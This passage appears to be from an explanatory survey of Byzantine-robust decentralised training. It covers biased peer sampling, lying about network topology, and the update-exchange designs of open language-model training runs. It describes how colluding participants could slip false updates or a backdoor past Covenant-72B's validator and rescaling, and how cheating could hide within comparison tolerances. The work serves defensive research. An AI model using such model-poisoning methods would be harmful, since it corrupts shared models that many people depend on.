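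The test placed the attackers at random, which favoured the fixed-graph rules. If the attackers had chosen their positions, those rules would have had to assume that all the Byzantine nodes could surround one honest node. The comparison also applies only where any machine can reach any other equally easily.

### Sampling that attackers cannot bias

RPEL's calculation assumes that every peer is equally likely to be sampled. If 20% of 10,000 nodes are Byzantine and make themselves twice as likely to be sampled as honest nodes, they fill a third of the average sample instead of a fifth. With samples of 76 peers, several honest nodes would then draw a Byzantine majority in every round, whereas the calculation predicted that none would in 1,000 rounds.

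A node with a complete and correct list of members can pick peers from it at random, and attackers can't influence the choice. In a large open network, nodes usually learn about one another by exchanging partial lists, and Byzantine nodes can fill theirs with other Byzantine nodes. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing hubs in such networks, cites several protocols developed for this problem outside machine learning, including Brahms (2008), SecureCyclon (2023) and Aupe (2024). None of them stops an attacker from registering many false identities, which raises the share of Byzantine nodes.

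RPEL also assumes that all nodes work in step and answer promptly. El Mrini and colleagues note that without this assumption, Byzantine nodes could delay their answers to slow down training. They leave open how to defend against this in networks where honest nodes can also be slow.

### Lying about the topology

Mobile devices can't sample at random from the whole network, because they can only reach nearby devices. To choose good partners, they may rely on reports about who is connected to whom, which Byzantine nodes can falsify by hiding honest neighbours, inventing links or repeating outdated reports.

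Honest nodes need many links to learn the true graph despite such lies. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala et al., 2026) cites a result by Nesterenko and Tixeuil for k Byzantine nodes. If the graph's connectivity is above k, honest nodes can either learn the topology or detect that some node is lying. To learn the topology despite the lies, they need connectivity above 2k, the same limit as for reaching agreement with a full map of the network. W-MSR avoids this problem because its nodes never use a map, but the multi-hop version needs one.

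Vaishnav and colleagues therefore aim for a local map with a confidence score for each link. In their protocol, DMTT, each device:

- records which neighbours it can reach directly and how reliably;
- collects signed reports about other links and checks whether several witnesses support them;
- keeps a trust score for each reporter, based on its past reports;
- averages models only with reachable neighbours that it trusts and whose models suit its own data.

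If node j has just delivered a message to node i but j's list of neighbours doesn't include i, then j is lying or its list is out of date. Node i can check this without outside information.

The DMTT experiments simulated 100 moving devices that learned to recognise human activities from body-worn sensors. Byzantine devices sent random noise as their models and claimed to be connected only to one another. DMTT kept honest devices' accuracy above 86% on one dataset and 82% on the other, with Byzantine shares from 10% to 80%. Devices using Krum or BALANCE didn't consistently beat devices that trained alone.

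An 80% Byzantine share doesn't contradict the one-third limit on agreement, because these devices don't have to agree. Each trains a model to suit its own user, so a device can stay safe by rejecting every model it receives, and at the highest Byzantine shares DMTT did little better than that. The attack was also easy to catch. A Byzantine device that leaves the honest device it is talking to out of its reported links fails the check every time, and the protocol gave Byzantine models no weight in any run. An attacker that reported its links truthfully and sent a subtly false model would pass that check and be a much harder test of the other safeguards.

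Choosing neighbours by trust changes the effective graph, because models mix only over the links that survive screening. The theorem by Vaishnav and colleagues bounds the weight that Byzantine models keep after screening, but it does not include r or µ2. Screening can remove honest devices with unusual data, so the surviving graph could have bottlenecks that the physical graph lacks.

### How open training runs exchange updates

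Several groups have trained language models on machines owned by different people and connected over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run they know of and summarise two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains Psyche, the system that trains Consilience. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report on Pluralis-8B, which 330 nodes helped train over 40 days.

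| Run | Parameters | Who could join | How updates travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | Joint averaging among all nodes |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Each node to all others, compressed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with enough hardware | Uploads to shared storage; all nodes download those that a validator selects |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Anyone whose software passes a check | Through the operator's own nodes, which do the averaging |

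None of these runs uses a sparse graph with a filter at each node. In the first three, every node ends a round with information from all the selected participants, which corresponds to a complete graph. Both r and µ2 are then as large as possible, and the shape of the network doesn't limit tolerance, which depends on the share of bad participants and how the system combines participants' updates.

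Compression makes this practical. In Covenant-72B, each participant trains for 30 steps and then sends only 64 of every 4,096 values, at 14 bits each including their positions. An update takes about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for the full model at 32 bits per parameter. Downloading 20 updates uses less traffic than downloading one uncompressed model from a neighbour, so a sparse graph would save little.

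Of the four, only Covenant-72B describes a defence against participants who send false updates. Lidin and colleagues use a validator that measures how much each sampled update lowers the loss on small batches of data. It also compares the improvement on the sender's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which exposes copied work. The validator then selects the updates to use, and the system rescales each one relative to the median length.

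This makes the validator a central point of trust. Attackers can also collude despite the rescaling. Suppose the validator selects 20 updates of length 1, of which 18 are honest and two are false. If the honest updates are mostly noise and at right angles to one another, together they contribute a vector of length 0.21 to the average, while two attackers who push in the same direction contribute one of length 0.10. A backdoor might also pass the loss test.

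Shared storage makes it harder for an attacker to send different updates to different participants, because they all download the same file. The attacker then behaves like a malicious node instead of a fully Byzantine one, unless it replaces the file between downloads. Psyche identifies each update by a hash of its content, so nodes that receive the same hash also get the same update. Its nodes announce these hashes by "gossip", which here means passing messages along, not averaging models with neighbours.

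Psyche can also reduce each transmitted value to its sign, which prevents a node from sending a huge number. Nous Research plans to detect cheating by giving two nodes the same work and comparing the results. But results from honest nodes differ slightly because of rounding and compression, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and attackers could hide small changes within it. Nous Research describes a practical implementation as an open problem.

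Pluralis-8B looks the most like decentralised training, but it also depends the most on its operator. Each worker holds only one of the model's seven stages. Every 20 steps, the workers in each stage average a small part of their parameters. Contributors send their values to the operator's nodes, which compute the average and send it back. Avraham and colleagues chose this design so that a contributor who disconnects can't spoil the round.

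The workers take a plain average, weighted by the number of samples each has processed, which doesn't limit how far a false value can move the result. The main barrier to an attacker is the software check when a worker joins. A newcomer whose copy of the model is out of date also has no weight in the average for its first 500 steps, but this guards against stale parameters, and an attacker could wait. A bad worker can also send false activations or gradients to the rest of the pipeline. The graph conditions don't cover this attack, because they only describe averaging between copies of the same parameters.

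Gensyn's *NoLoCo* is the closest match to random peer sampling. Each copy of the model trains for several steps and then averages its parameters with one random peer. The method has been tested on up to 1,000 internet-connected graphics processors. Gensyn reports that it makes synchronisation about ten times faster than averaging among all copies, but describes no defence against Byzantine nodes.

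A node that pulls from a single peer has only two models, its own and the peer's, so it has no majority to rely on. If 5% of 1,000 nodes are Byzantine and training takes 1,000 synchronisations, each node would have to pull from 16 peers for a 99% chance that every honest node always has an honest majority. The method would then lose much of the speed it gains.
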